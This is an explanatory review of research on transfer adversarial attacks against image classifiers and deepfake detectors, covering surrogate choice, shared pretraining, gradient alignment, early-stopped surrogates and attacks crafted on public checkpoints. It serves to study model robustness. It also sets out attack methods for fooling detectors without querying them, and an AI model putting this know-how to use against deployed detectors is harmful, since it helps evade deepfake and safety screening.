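Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, one of the two attacks, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They originally built it to test defences, because researchers kept publishing ones that others later broke. They attributed much of this to poorly tuned attacks, so they made one that needs no tuning. When they tested more than 50 models with it, nearly all were weaker than their developers had reported. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark.

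The core of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and can stall if that size is wrong. Auto-PGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget and checks progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. With a budget of 8, the steps start at 16 and can shrink to 8, then 4, and so on, while the projection keeps every change within 8.

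AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, FAB, and Square Attack. FAB searches for a small change to the input that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. Mamede and colleagues left out one version of Auto-PGD because its loss requires at least three labels and their detectors have two. They ran the remaining attacks, including Square Attack, on the surrogate, so the attacker sent no queries to the target.

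The other attack, CW-EOT, combines two older ideas. "CW" stands for Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defeated a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. One of their loss functions uses the difference between the correct label's score and the highest score for any other label. When that difference changes sign, the model misclassifies the input.

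EOT stands for expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced because adversarial examples often stopped working when the viewing angle changed. The attacker applies random changes to the image at every step, such as small rotations, and looks for a perturbation that works on average across them.

Mamede and colleagues put the two together in this loss, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

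$$L(x,\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\max\big\{m_s(T(x+\delta)) + \kappa,\; 0\big\}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the fake image, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $T$ is a random transformation. $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over such transformations, which the attack estimates from ten samples at each of its 100 steps. The margin $m_s$ measures how far the surrogate is from changing its answer:

$$m_s(x) = \mathrm{logit}(p_s(x)) - \mathrm{logit}(\tau_s), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

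$p_s(x)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to "fake", and $\tau_s$ is the threshold above which it flags an image. The margin is positive when the surrogate flags the image and negative when it does not. If the threshold is 0.5 and the surrogate gives an image a probability of 0.9, the margin is about 2.2. Mamede and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1, so the loss for this image is about 3.2. The loss reaches zero only when the margin has fallen to −1, at a probability of about 0.27, so the attack tries to push the probability some way below the threshold.

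The transformations were rotations of up to 3 degrees, shifts of up to 3% of the image, rescaling by up to 3%, and a little noise.

AutoAttack fooled the surrogate itself 99.78% of the time on average and CW-EOT 99.96%, so when either attack failed to fool a target, it was because the examples did not transfer.

### How much each shared property adds

Mamede and colleagues used matched contrasts, in which one property changes and the others stay fixed. Simple averages would mix several effects, because two detectors that differ in pretraining may also differ in architecture.

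The pretraining comparison holds the architecture and training data of both models fixed. For example, the surrogate might be a ResNet34 trained on swapped faces and the target a Swin-T trained on edited faces. Each model has one version pretrained on ImageNet and another pretrained on face recognition, which makes four surrogate-target pairs. The surrogate and target share their pretraining in two of these pairs and differ in the other two. The contrast for this combination is the difference between the average attack success rates of the two groups. The overall result is the average contrast across all 870 usable combinations.

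The results in the table are in percentage points, so a 10-point rise could be from 5% to 15%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining data | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Fake training images | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
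| Architecture family only | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

The last row compares two different convolutional networks, or two different transformers, with one of each.

Under AutoAttack, shared pretraining added about three times as much as shared training data, and shared architecture added more than both together. Under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data mattered more than architecture, but the intervals for pretraining and training data overlap too much to tell which added more. Whether shared pretraining adds more than shared training data therefore depends on the attack, even with the same detectors and images.

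All eight contrasts remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The 3,540 pairs are not independent, because every detector appears in many of them, so Mamede and colleagues recalculated each result with one detector left out at a time and based the intervals on how much the result changed. They also left out whole architectures and whole sets of fakes. The largest effects were still those of architecture under AutoAttack and of pretraining and training data under CW-EOT.

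Sharing some training images did not always improve transfer. The full set of fakes included every edited face used to train the edited-face specialists. Yet CW-EOT succeeded only 13–14% of the time between those specialists and the detectors trained on all the fakes, compared with 24–34% between the latter and the other specialists. These averages are unmatched, so other differences may have contributed.

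Detectors that shared pretraining also tended to share other settings. Nearly all the ImageNet detectors rescaled pixel values in one way and the face recognition detectors in another, and the two groups used different learning rates. Mamede and colleagues searched for good settings only for the face recognition group. These differences could account for some of the 9.39 and 21.25 points.

### One surrogate, or the best of many

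Most surrogates did badly against most targets. Averaged over all pairs, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. An attacker who knew nothing about the target and picked a surrogate at random from the other 59 detectors could expect similar rates.

Mamede and colleagues then counted the images on which at least one surrogate fooled the target. They call this an oracle because it relies on knowing which perturbed version worked. If three surrogates each fool a target on 20 out of 100 images, and no two succeed on the same image, their average success rate is 20%, but the oracle's is 60%.

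The oracle averaged 96.37% when both attacks and every detector except the target were available. This assumes access to many detectors closely related to the target, including some with the same architecture and pretraining.

The strict oracle excludes the surrogates closest to the target, namely those with the same architecture and those whose training data included all of the target's fakes. Its average success rate was 29.71% with AutoAttack, 62.59% with CW-EOT, and 64.48% with whichever attack worked better on each image. An attacker who could find the right version of each image could therefore succeed without knowing the target's architecture or full training data.

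For a target trained on one type of fake, the strict oracle has 60 versions of each image, from 30 surrogates and two attacks. For a target trained on all types, it has 80 versions. It counts a success if at least one version fools the target, but an attacker who did not try them on the target would have to guess which one. The 64.48% is therefore an upper bound on what these surrogates and attacks could achieve without feedback from the target. A larger collection of surrogates might do better.

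The strict oracle also restricts pretraining less than it restricts anything else. The attacker can use surrogates pretrained on the same data as the target, and these always make up half of the available surrogates. Mamede and colleagues do not report the rate without them, but it would probably be lower, given how much shared pretraining added under CW-EOT.

Public checkpoints may make it easy to build a collection of surrogates, but attacks using a single surrogate fine-tuned from an arbitrary checkpoint still failed on most images.

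### The same checkpoint or only the same source data

Both studies found that transfer depends on the pair of models. In Bortsova and colleagues, when surrogate and target shared an architecture, the best surrogate on average was always the one with the same kind of initialization as the target. Mamede and colleagues found that attacks from face-pretrained detectors on ImageNet-pretrained ones did not differ significantly in success from attacks in the other direction, with either attack method. Neither study supports the idea that a particular kind of pretraining makes a surrogate strong against all targets.

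They also show that shared pretraining can help when surrogate and target have different architectures and so cannot have the same checkpoint. On retinal photographs, a pretrained surrogate with the other architecture lowered a pretrained target to 0.24, compared with 0.86 for a randomly initialised surrogate. In the deepfake study, surrogate and target had different architectures in 750 of the 870 combinations behind the pretraining contrast, so the 9.39 and 21.25 points mostly measure the effect of shared source data. The exception was tissue slides, where shared pretraining gave no benefit across architectures.

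The additional gain from having the exact checkpoint is harder to determine because, in both studies, two networks with the same checkpoint also have the same architecture. When Mamede and colleagues compared pairs with and without a shared architecture, the pairs that shared one also shared a checkpoint in 40 of the 90 combinations. Some of the 22.34 points they attribute to architecture under AutoAttack may therefore come from the shared checkpoint.

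The medical results do not clearly resolve this, because a shared architecture may simply strengthen whatever else two networks share. On chest X-rays, matching the surrogate's initialisation to a pretrained target's lowered the AUC by 0.24 when the two had the same architecture and by 0.09 when they had different ones. Identical starting weights might account for the extra 0.15. But there was a similar gap for randomly initialised targets, where matching lowered the AUC by 0.15 with the same architecture and by 0.01 with a different one, even though those networks had no starting weights in common.

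It is also unknown how much the results would vary between training runs. Bortsova and colleagues trained one target and one surrogate for each combination of task, architecture and initialization. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector once, all with the same random seed, so their confidence intervals reflect only differences among the 60 detectors.

An experiment to separate the effect of sharing a checkpoint from that of sharing pretraining data would need two ImageNet checkpoints of the same architecture, from separate training runs. The experimenter would fine-tune the target from one checkpoint and a surrogate from each, using the same images and settings. If attacks from the surrogate that shared the target's checkpoint transferred clearly better over several repetitions, attackers would have good reason to find out exactly which checkpoint the target's owner had used.

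## Why fine-tuned models share weaknesses with the model they started from

Pretraining might help an attacker because the surrogate and the target start from the same weights, because fine-tuned models keep features learned in pretraining, or because pretraining makes the surrogate more accurate. None of these explanations has been confirmed or ruled out.

### One perturbation and two targets

A linear classifier with four inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it labels a particular image correctly when its margin, the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, is positive, and incorrectly when the margin is negative.

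The surrogate has weights (2, −1, 1, −2), and the attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.1. FGSM lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which reduces the surrogate's margin by 0.6. The attacker then tries the same perturbation on two targets.

| | Weights | Margin before | Change | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
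| Target A | (1, −2, 1, −1) | 0.3 | −0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Target B | (1, 2, −1, −1) | 0.3 | −0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.1 | 0.4 |

Target A now misclassifies the image, while target B classifies it correctly by a wider margin than before. The two targets are equally fragile, because their weights have the same sizes and an attacker who knew the weights could reduce either margin by 0.5. Target A's weights all have the same signs as the surrogate's, so the transferred perturbation reduces its margin by as much as a white-box attack would. Target B's second and third weights have the opposite signs, and the second is its largest, so the same perturbation widens its margin.

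Neural networks are not linear, but over a small change their loss is nearly so. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this to work out how much a transferred perturbation should raise the target's loss. Their formula limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel. With $L_S$ for the surrogate's loss and $L_T$ for the target's, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient has this effect:

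$$\Delta L_T \approx \epsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x L_T \rVert_2 \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\nabla_x L_S \cdot \nabla_x L_T}{\lVert \nabla_x L_S \rVert_2 \, \lVert \nabla_x L_T \rVert_2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine, called the gradient alignment, is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A white-box attacker has an alignment of 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box damage that the transferred attack does.

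In the example, the alignment is 0.84 for target A and 0.12 for target B. Target B's alignment is slightly positive because a limit on overall length lets the attacker put most of the change into the first and fourth inputs, where target B agrees with the surrogate. FGSM changes all four inputs equally, so target B's large second weight makes the result negative.

The length of the target's gradient, $\lVert \nabla_x L_T \rVert_2$, measures how sensitive the target's loss is to small changes in its input, and does not depend on the surrogate. A transfer attack may therefore succeed because the target is very sensitive or because its gradient is well aligned with the surrogate's, and only alignment is a shared weakness. Sensitivity might explain why Bortsova and colleagues found pretrained chest X-ray classifiers vulnerable even to attacks made with some randomly initialised surrogates.

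Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, including linear models and small neural networks. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced perturbations more like those of a white-box attack on the target, and caused a larger fraction of the damage that attack caused. They found the same pattern in classifiers that detect Android malware. An attacker cannot use alignment to choose a surrogate because measuring it requires the target's gradient.

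### Boundaries that lie close together

The formula describes small changes near the original image. To fool a target, the perturbation must also carry the image across the target's decision boundary. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. They recorded how far an image had to move in a fixed direction before each of two models changed its label, then took the difference.

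They compared logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine and a small neural network on handwritten digits and Android malware. They moved each image in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest example from another class, and in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions. For example, logistic regression typically changed its label after a digit had moved a distance of about 4 towards the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 away from that point. The main exception was the support vector machine. In its adversarial directions, the other models' boundaries were at quite different distances.

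An image can have many adversarial directions. For one small network trained on digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions at right angles to each other, of which 25 also fooled a second network. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, of which only 2 transferred. Combining directions may require a larger perturbation. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), the distance to a single network's boundary grew with every direction added to the set, with most of the increase coming from the first few.

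Some of this closeness comes from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then shifted each digit along it towards the other class, without using any model. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a convolutional network's fell from 99.9% to 76%. Models trained on the same images can therefore share a weakness without sharing any starting weights. These experiments used small models trained from scratch, so they don't show whether pretraining brings decision boundaries closer still. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) notes that researchers have rarely studied how the boundaries of different models relate.

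### Fragility after fine-tuning

To study what fine-tuned networks inherit, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks on seven datasets in three ways: from scratch, by tuning only the last layer of an ImageNet checkpoint, and by fine-tuning all the layers of the checkpoint. Six of the datasets contain ordinary photographs, and the seventh, Alphabet, contains noisy images of the 26 letters.

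They attacked each network with ten-step PGD, using the network's own gradient. They give the budget as ε = 0.5 without stating the pixel scale. The scale is probably 0 to 255, because they also tried ε = 2.0, which is larger than the whole range of a 0 to 1 scale. If so, the attack changed each pixel by at most half an intensity level. The table gives accuracy before and under this attack, in per cent.

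| Dataset | From scratch | Last-layer tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 → 40.23 | 86.45 → 3.38 | 89.78 → 15.70 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | 81.29 → 53.45 | 91.03 → 10.34 | 94.27 → 28.33 |
| Flowers | 61.29 → 55.96 | 87.98 → 8.23 | 91.98 → 27.86 |
| Cars | 74.54 → 53.61 | 41.90 → 0.12 | 81.25 → 18.57 |
| Food | 74.52 → 28.24 | 58.59 → 0.74 | 78.93 → 22.30 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.44 → 57.33 | 78.48 → 0.00 | 95.54 → 1.34 |
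| Alphabet | 100.00 → 99.92 | 59.60 → 0.00 | 99.94 → 2.90 |

On every dataset, the network trained from scratch kept the most accuracy under attack, and the network with only its last layer tuned kept the least. On CIFAR-10, the fully fine-tuned network and the one trained from scratch were almost equally accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy cannot explain why the fine-tuned network got only 1.34% right under attack while the one trained from scratch got 57.33%. Updating all the weights reduced the vulnerability inherited from the pretrained model, but most of it remained.

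The networks trained from scratch were less robust than they appear in the table. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, their accuracy on the six photograph datasets fell to between 2.45% and 18.61%. Zhang and colleagues tried four other combinations of attack and budget on the seven datasets, and the fully fine-tuned network still did worse than the one trained from scratch in 26 of the 28 comparisons.

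All these attacks are white-box. They show that pretrained networks are fragile, which in the formula means they have large gradients. A transfer attack depends on two pretrained networks sharing the same weakness, which these attacks do not show.

Zhang and colleagues also ran images of letters through two backbones, one trained on ImageNet and one on letters, and measured how much the features changed for a given change in the pixels. The ImageNet backbone's features changed about eleven times as much. Across the seven datasets, fine-tuned networks tended to lose more accuracy under attack when the new images were less similar to ImageNet.

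This is consistent with the medical results, in which shared pretraining increased transfer least on the task where it did not improve accuracy. A network can be very easy to fool with perturbations computed from its own gradient and still be little affected by perturbations from another network.

### Non-robust features and what fine-tuning keeps

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fragility to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict but that a very small change to the input can reverse. For example, a faint texture might measure +0.02 in most photographs of cats and −0.02 in most photographs of dogs. A network becomes more accurate by using this texture, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.03 can make the network classify a cat as a dog. Ear shape also helps distinguish cats from dogs, but altering it would take a much larger change to the image.

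Two networks that rely on the texture will both be wrong when it flips. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a similar earlier argument, that classifiers relying on the same weak features misclassify the same adversarial examples. Changing the texture in the same direction raises both networks' losses, so their gradients are partly aligned.

If fine-tuning keeps such features, the fine-tuned network's internal responses should still resemble the checkpoint's. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which compares how two networks respond to the same images. The method finds a weighted mix of neurons in one network whose responses rise and fall with those of a mix in the other, then finds further pairs and averages the correlations. A high average means that the two networks represent the images in much the same way, even if no individual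 neurons match.

On most of the datasets, the fine-tuned network was more similar to the ImageNet checkpoint than to a network trained from scratch on the same images, both in the early layers and across the whole backbone. The fine-tuned and from-scratch networks were somewhat more alike in their early layers than overall, perhaps because edges and simple textures are useful for any kind of image. However, the similarity measure covers everything a network represents and can't separate the fragile features from the rest.

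### A perturbation made on the checkpoint

Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations to test whether the fragile features survive fine-tuning. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image, unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which is made for one image. Theirs pushed every image towards one chosen label.

The universal perturbation made for the fine-tuned letter classifier looked like noise to a person, yet the network classified the pattern on its own as the letter A with 100% confidence. The perturbation for the network trained from scratch contained recognisable parts of a letter. When tested on copies of the fine-tuned network saved during its training, that network's perturbation already had a very high success rate at the start, when the network had learned little from the letters. The weakness therefore probably came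 from its pretraining on ImageNet.

The test closest to a transfer attack used the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues made universal perturbations on the pretrained ImageNet model, then added them to images for networks fine-tuned from that model and for networks trained from scratch. The perturbations clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly changed that of the networks trained from scratch. They plot these drops but don't list the figures. Making the perturbations required only the pretrained checkpoint, not the gradients of any fine-tuned network.

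This is good evidence that a checkpoint passes on particular weaknesses, but the fine-tuned networks were more sensitive to begin with, so a perturbation from an unrelated model might have harmed them more too. Zhang and colleagues reason that a universal perturbation depends on the model it was made for, and that its success must therefore come from inherited features. A more direct check would also test universal perturbations of the same size from an unrelated network. If these had little effect on the fine-tuned networks, features inherited from the checkpoint would be the better explanation.

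The test also favours the attacker, who has the checkpoint the target was fine-tuned from and therefore knows its architecture. The perturbations were made to fool only the original model, and an attacker could go further by designing them to survive fine-tuning.

### Starting weights or source features

These tests can't separate the effect of identical starting weights from that of retained source features, because every fine-tuned network started from the checkpoint used to study it. A network could resemble the checkpoint internally because its weights barely moved, or because the ImageNet features were so useful that training preserved them.

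The retinal results across architectures show that identical weights are not the whole explanation. Networks pretrained separately on ImageNet can learn the same non-robust features because those features are in the images. If a faint texture distinguishes cats from dogs in ImageNet, using it can help any network trained on ImageNet tell them apart.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a fine-tuned network's fragility depends on the data used to pretrain it. They pretrained networks on either ten classes of ImageNet animals or CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images each, and then fine-tuned them to classify pets. The networks pretrained on ImageNet animals lost 77.56% of their accuracy under attack, compared with 57.85% for those pretrained on CIFAR-10, although they were more accurate on clean images (75.91% compared with 62.85%). The attacks were white-box, so the results are evidence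 that retained features make networks fragile, but only indirect evidence that they make attacks transfer.

Both explanations can be true. Networks fine-tuned from different checkpoints may rely on similar features, but networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint also start with those features encoded in the same weights. An attacker who has the target's checkpoint should therefore have an extra advantage when fine-tuning has left those weights mostly unchanged.

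### Accurate surrogates that transfer poorly

The medical comparisons count against the remaining explanation, that pretraining helps by making surrogates more accurate. Tramèr and colleagues also built an example in which accuracy does not make models at all similar. They trained a linear model and a slightly more complex quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

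They then marked two pixels in the centre of every image. The two values had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel alone identifies the digit, so the linear model ignored the mark, but the quadratic model could multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product. After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool, the linear one by ordinary adversarial examples and the quadratic one by flipping the signs of the two pixels, but neither attack transferred to the other model. The dataset is artificial, but it shows that two models can solve the same task with unrelated features.

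Demontis and colleagues compared surrogates that were about equally accurate and found that attacks made on simpler ones transferred better on average. For each type of model, they trained a simple version and a more complex one, mostly by varying the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The simpler versions worked almost as well as surrogates when trained on only a fifth of the images, so an attacker with data similar to the owner's may not need much of it. Complex surrogates probably do worse because their loss changes a lot when they are retrained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data, so the target may not share the details that an attack exploits.

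### Stopping the surrogate's training early

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, deliberately made surrogates that were worse at the task. They saved copies of networks throughout training and crafted adversarial examples on each copy. They call a surrogate undertrained if it has had less training than the best version and has a higher validation loss.

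The CIFAR-10 experiments used a 20-step version of FGSM with ε = 0.05, presumably on a 0 to 1 scale. Attacks made with a fully trained ResNet18 surrogate reduced the accuracy of a GoogLeNet target to 35.42%, while attacks made with an undertrained one reduced it to 5.61%. Against a separately trained ResNet18, the figures were 22.40% and 2.20%. For nearly all the attacks tested, the best point to stop training a surrogate was the same for every target. An attacker could therefore find that point by testing attacks on other models, without querying the real target.

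Undertraining the surrogate generally helped less on ImageNet. With a momentum-based attack, a fully trained DenseNet121 surrogate reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 30.73%, while an undertrained one reduced it to 18.21%. MobileNetV2 was an exception, as its fully trained version was a slightly better surrogate against three of the five targets. Undertraining also gave no benefit when both the surrogate and the target had been trained on adversarial examples and were robust to iterative attacks.

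Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, in *Going Further* (2023), found a similar advantage for surrogates whose training was stopped early. They trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on CIFAR-10 and attacked nine targets with ε = 4/255 on a 0 to 1 scale, using only images that every target had classified correctly. The average success rate was 56.66% with the fully trained surrogate and 70.54% with the best early-stopped one. On ImageNet the gain was usually a few percentage points, and one of the ten targets became slightly harder to fool.

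Gradient alignment accounts for only part of this. Miller and Vosoughi saw alignment rise sharply around when transfer improved, but it often stayed high while transfer later declined. They also measured curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. When curvature is high, an iterative attack can get stuck on a small peak in the surrogate's loss that the target does not have. Curvature was lower at the best stopping point than at the end of training. A statistical model that combined alignment, curvature and the surrogate's architecture explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy after the attack.

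Other researchers had proposed that stopping a surrogate's training early improves transfer because networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. A surrogate stopped early would then rely less on features peculiar to itself. Gubri and colleagues tested this explanation by training surrogates on altered versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. If the explanation were right, transfer should have kept rising for surrogates trained on the non-robust version and fallen for those trained on the robust one. Instead, both kinds of surrogate transferred best at about the same points in training as a surrogate trained on the original images.

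This result is compatible with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, because fine-tuned networks may inherit non-robust features from a checkpoint even if those features do not explain why stopping training early helps.

Gubri and colleagues attribute that benefit to sharpness instead, meaning how much the training loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. In their experiments, sharpness dropped each time the learning rate (the size of the updates to the weights) was cut, and transfer peaked a few passes through the data later. They then fully trained a surrogate with a method that avoids sharp solutions. Its attacks succeeded about 86% of the time on average against the same nine CIFAR-10 targets, although it was no better at classifying ordinary images.

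Accuracy still matters up to a point. Transfer peaked only after the surrogate had finished its initial phase of rapid learning, and an untrained network would have nothing useful in common with a target. After that phase, more training can make a surrogate more accurate while making attacks built on it transfer less well. The surrogates in these experiments were trained from scratch, so the results don't show how long an attacker should fine-tune a pretrained one. Stopping early would keep the surrogate closer to the public checkpoint, which should help most against a target whose owner also changed the checkpoint very little.

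## How far a public checkpoint alone takes an attacker

An attacker who knows which public checkpoint the target started from can skip fine-tuning and craft adversarial examples directly on the published weights. The claim that pretraining makes attacks take little effort should hold best in this case.

### What an attack costs

An attacker may need labelled images, computing power and queries to the target. The surrogate classifier needs labelled images to learn its task, but with a public checkpoint, the attacker can train only the final layer. ResNet-18's backbone turns each image into 512 features, so a final layer for ten classes has 512 × 10 weights plus one constant per class, or 5,130 parameters. That is less than 0.05% of the network's roughly 11.2 million parameters.

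Since the backbone doesn't change during last-layer tuning, the attacker can compute each image's features once and store them. With 5,000 labelled images, that takes 5,000 forward passes, followed by fitting a small linear classifier. Full fine-tuning for 20 epochs on the same images takes 100,000 forward and backward passes. With either surrogate, crafting adversarial examples from 1,000 images with 20-step PGD takes another 20,000 forward and backward passes, which is more computation than training the last-layer surrogate.

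An attacker who instead queries the target 1,000 times per image would send a million queries for those 1,000 images.

| Attack | Labelled training images | Weights to train (ResNet-18, ten classes) | Queries before the finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the target | None | None | Hundreds to 100,000, depending on the method |
| Surrogate trained from scratch | Many | 11.2 million | None |
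| Fully fine-tuned surrogate | Some | 11.2 million, from a good start | None |
| Last-layer tuned surrogate | Some | 5,130 | None |
| The bare checkpoint | None | None | None |

The table leaves out the cost of finding out which checkpoint the owner used.

### Attacking features instead of labels

A self-supervised backbone, one that learned from unlabelled images, outputs features but no label, so the attacker has no classification loss to raise. Arakelyan and colleagues replace it with a loss that compares the features of the original image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde{x}$:

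$$L_B(x, \tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\big(B(x), B(\tilde{x})\big)$$

$B(x)$ is the backbone's feature vector for image $x$. The loss is 0 when the feature vectors of the original and perturbed images point in the same direction, and it grows as the angle between them increases. The attacker runs ordinary PGD on this loss, which uses neither labels nor final layers. PGD has to start from a random point within the perturbation budget because the cosine is at its maximum at the original image, so the gradient there is zero.

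A large change in the features may leave the label unchanged. Suppose the backbone gives two features, and the owner's final layer outputs "cat" whenever the first is larger than the second. An image with features (3, 1) is labeled "cat". An attack that moves them to (1, 3) reaches a loss of 0.4 and changes the label. One that moves them to (3, −3) reaches a higher loss, 0.55, but the label is still "cat". *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* describes the same difficulty, that a perturbation made without labels may only move the image around inside its own class.

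The cosine can also mislead when features are not centred on zero, which *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) reports for some backbones. For example, the features (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The paper therefore subtracts the average features of a set of sample images before comparing. The formula above does not, so it may miss differences that affect the owner's classifier.

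Attacks of this kind predate today's large backbones. In 2018, Bolun Wang and colleagues (*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*) altered an image until its internal features in a public model matched those of another image, so that a classifier built on that model would tend to give both the same label. In 2019, Rezaei and Liu (*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*) removed the need for an image from the target class. They made inputs that strongly activated one feature at a time, which is likely to trigger some label in whatever final layer the owner has added.

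### Classifiers from 21 known backbones

Arakelyan and colleagues ran the largest test of an attacker who knows the checkpoint. They took 21 public backbones, covering five architectures and nine kinds of self-supervised pretraining, and trained classifiers from each one for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes), Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers. They added one or three new final layers and tuned either all the weights or only those layers.

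That makes 16 classifiers per backbone and 336 in all. The researchers report 352, and the other 16 are probably a second set trained from one backbone for a separate test. Each classifier served as the target, with the others from the same backbone as surrogates. This gives about 5,000 ordered pairs, so the reported total of about 20,000 comparisons presumably counts each pair under several attacks.

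Transfer attacks fell furthest short of a white-box attack on the same target when the surrogate's tuning mode differed from the target's, meaning one had all its weights tuned and the other only its final layers. Not knowing the target's dataset mattered second most, and the number of final layers mattered least. An attacker who doesn't know the tuning mode can easily train one surrogate of each kind, but getting the target's dataset may be impossible.

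Attacks from surrogates were nearly as successful as white-box attacks when the target's owner had tuned only the final layers, but much weaker when the owner had tuned all the weights. In the latter case, knowing more about the target hardly helped. The ranking therefore applies mainly to targets whose owners left the backbone unchanged.

The attack on the bare backbone did better than the attacks on almost all the surrogates. Arakelyan and colleagues write that it was highly effective whatever the target's tuning mode, dataset or number of final layers. They plot these comparisons but don't list the success rates, so their text doesn't show how much full fine-tuning weakened the attack.

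An attack that uses only the public checkpoint can beat one that uses a trained surrogate, possibly because fine-tuning moves the surrogate and the target away from the checkpoint in different directions. The target may then be more like the checkpoint than like the surrogate. The surrogate's final layers also direct the attack towards the surrogate's labels, which may be unrelated to the target owner's task.

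Average success for each backbone ranged from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100, but only from 25% to 50% on Flowers and from 44% to 50% on Pets. These rates include images that the target already misclassified, and Arakelyan and colleagues do not report the classifiers' accuracy before the attack. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time among ten equally common classes and 99% of the time among 100. The highest rates, from backbones trained to colour photographs, are therefore about what guessing would give. Either the attack reduced those classifiers' accuracy to chance, or they were poor classifiers to begin with.

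They also do not state the perturbation budget, referring instead to standard settings from earlier studies, so readers can't tell whether the attack would succeed with changes as small as those in the medical or deepfake experiments.

### Two claims that go beyond the evidence

Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that attacking the backbone works better than strong black-box methods with a sizeable query budget. They compared it with Square Attack, the score-based part of AutoAttack, but allowed Square Attack only 10 queries per image. They say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000, so Square Attack had at most a hundredth of a normal budget. The result is relevant to an attacker whom a service cuts off after ten queries, but it doesn't show that a public checkpoint is more useful than an ordinary query attack.

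Their second claim is that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything about the target except its weights. To test this, they fine-tuned two sets of classifiers from one ResNet-50 backbone, using the same datasets and tuning modes but different batch sizes (the number of images the network sees before each update). One set served as the targets, and the other as the surrogates that an attacker could train knowing everything about the target except its weights. On average, attacks built on the bare backbone worked at least as well as attacks built on the matching surrogate.

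But the matching surrogates also started from the target's checkpoint, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the target's weights was missing only the changes made by fine-tuning. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that once an attacker has the checkpoint, knowing the owner's dataset and tuning recipe adds little. That still matters, because it means the attacker can do without labelled images and training. To test the claim as worded, the matching surrogates would have to start from random weights or another checkpoint. The experiment also covers only one backbone, so the result may not hold for others.

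### Perturbations made before the target exists

An attacker can even prepare the attack before anyone fine-tunes the checkpoint. Ban and Dong made universal perturbations this way in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). The attacker can store such a perturbation and use it later against any classifier built from that checkpoint, whatever the owner's task and data.

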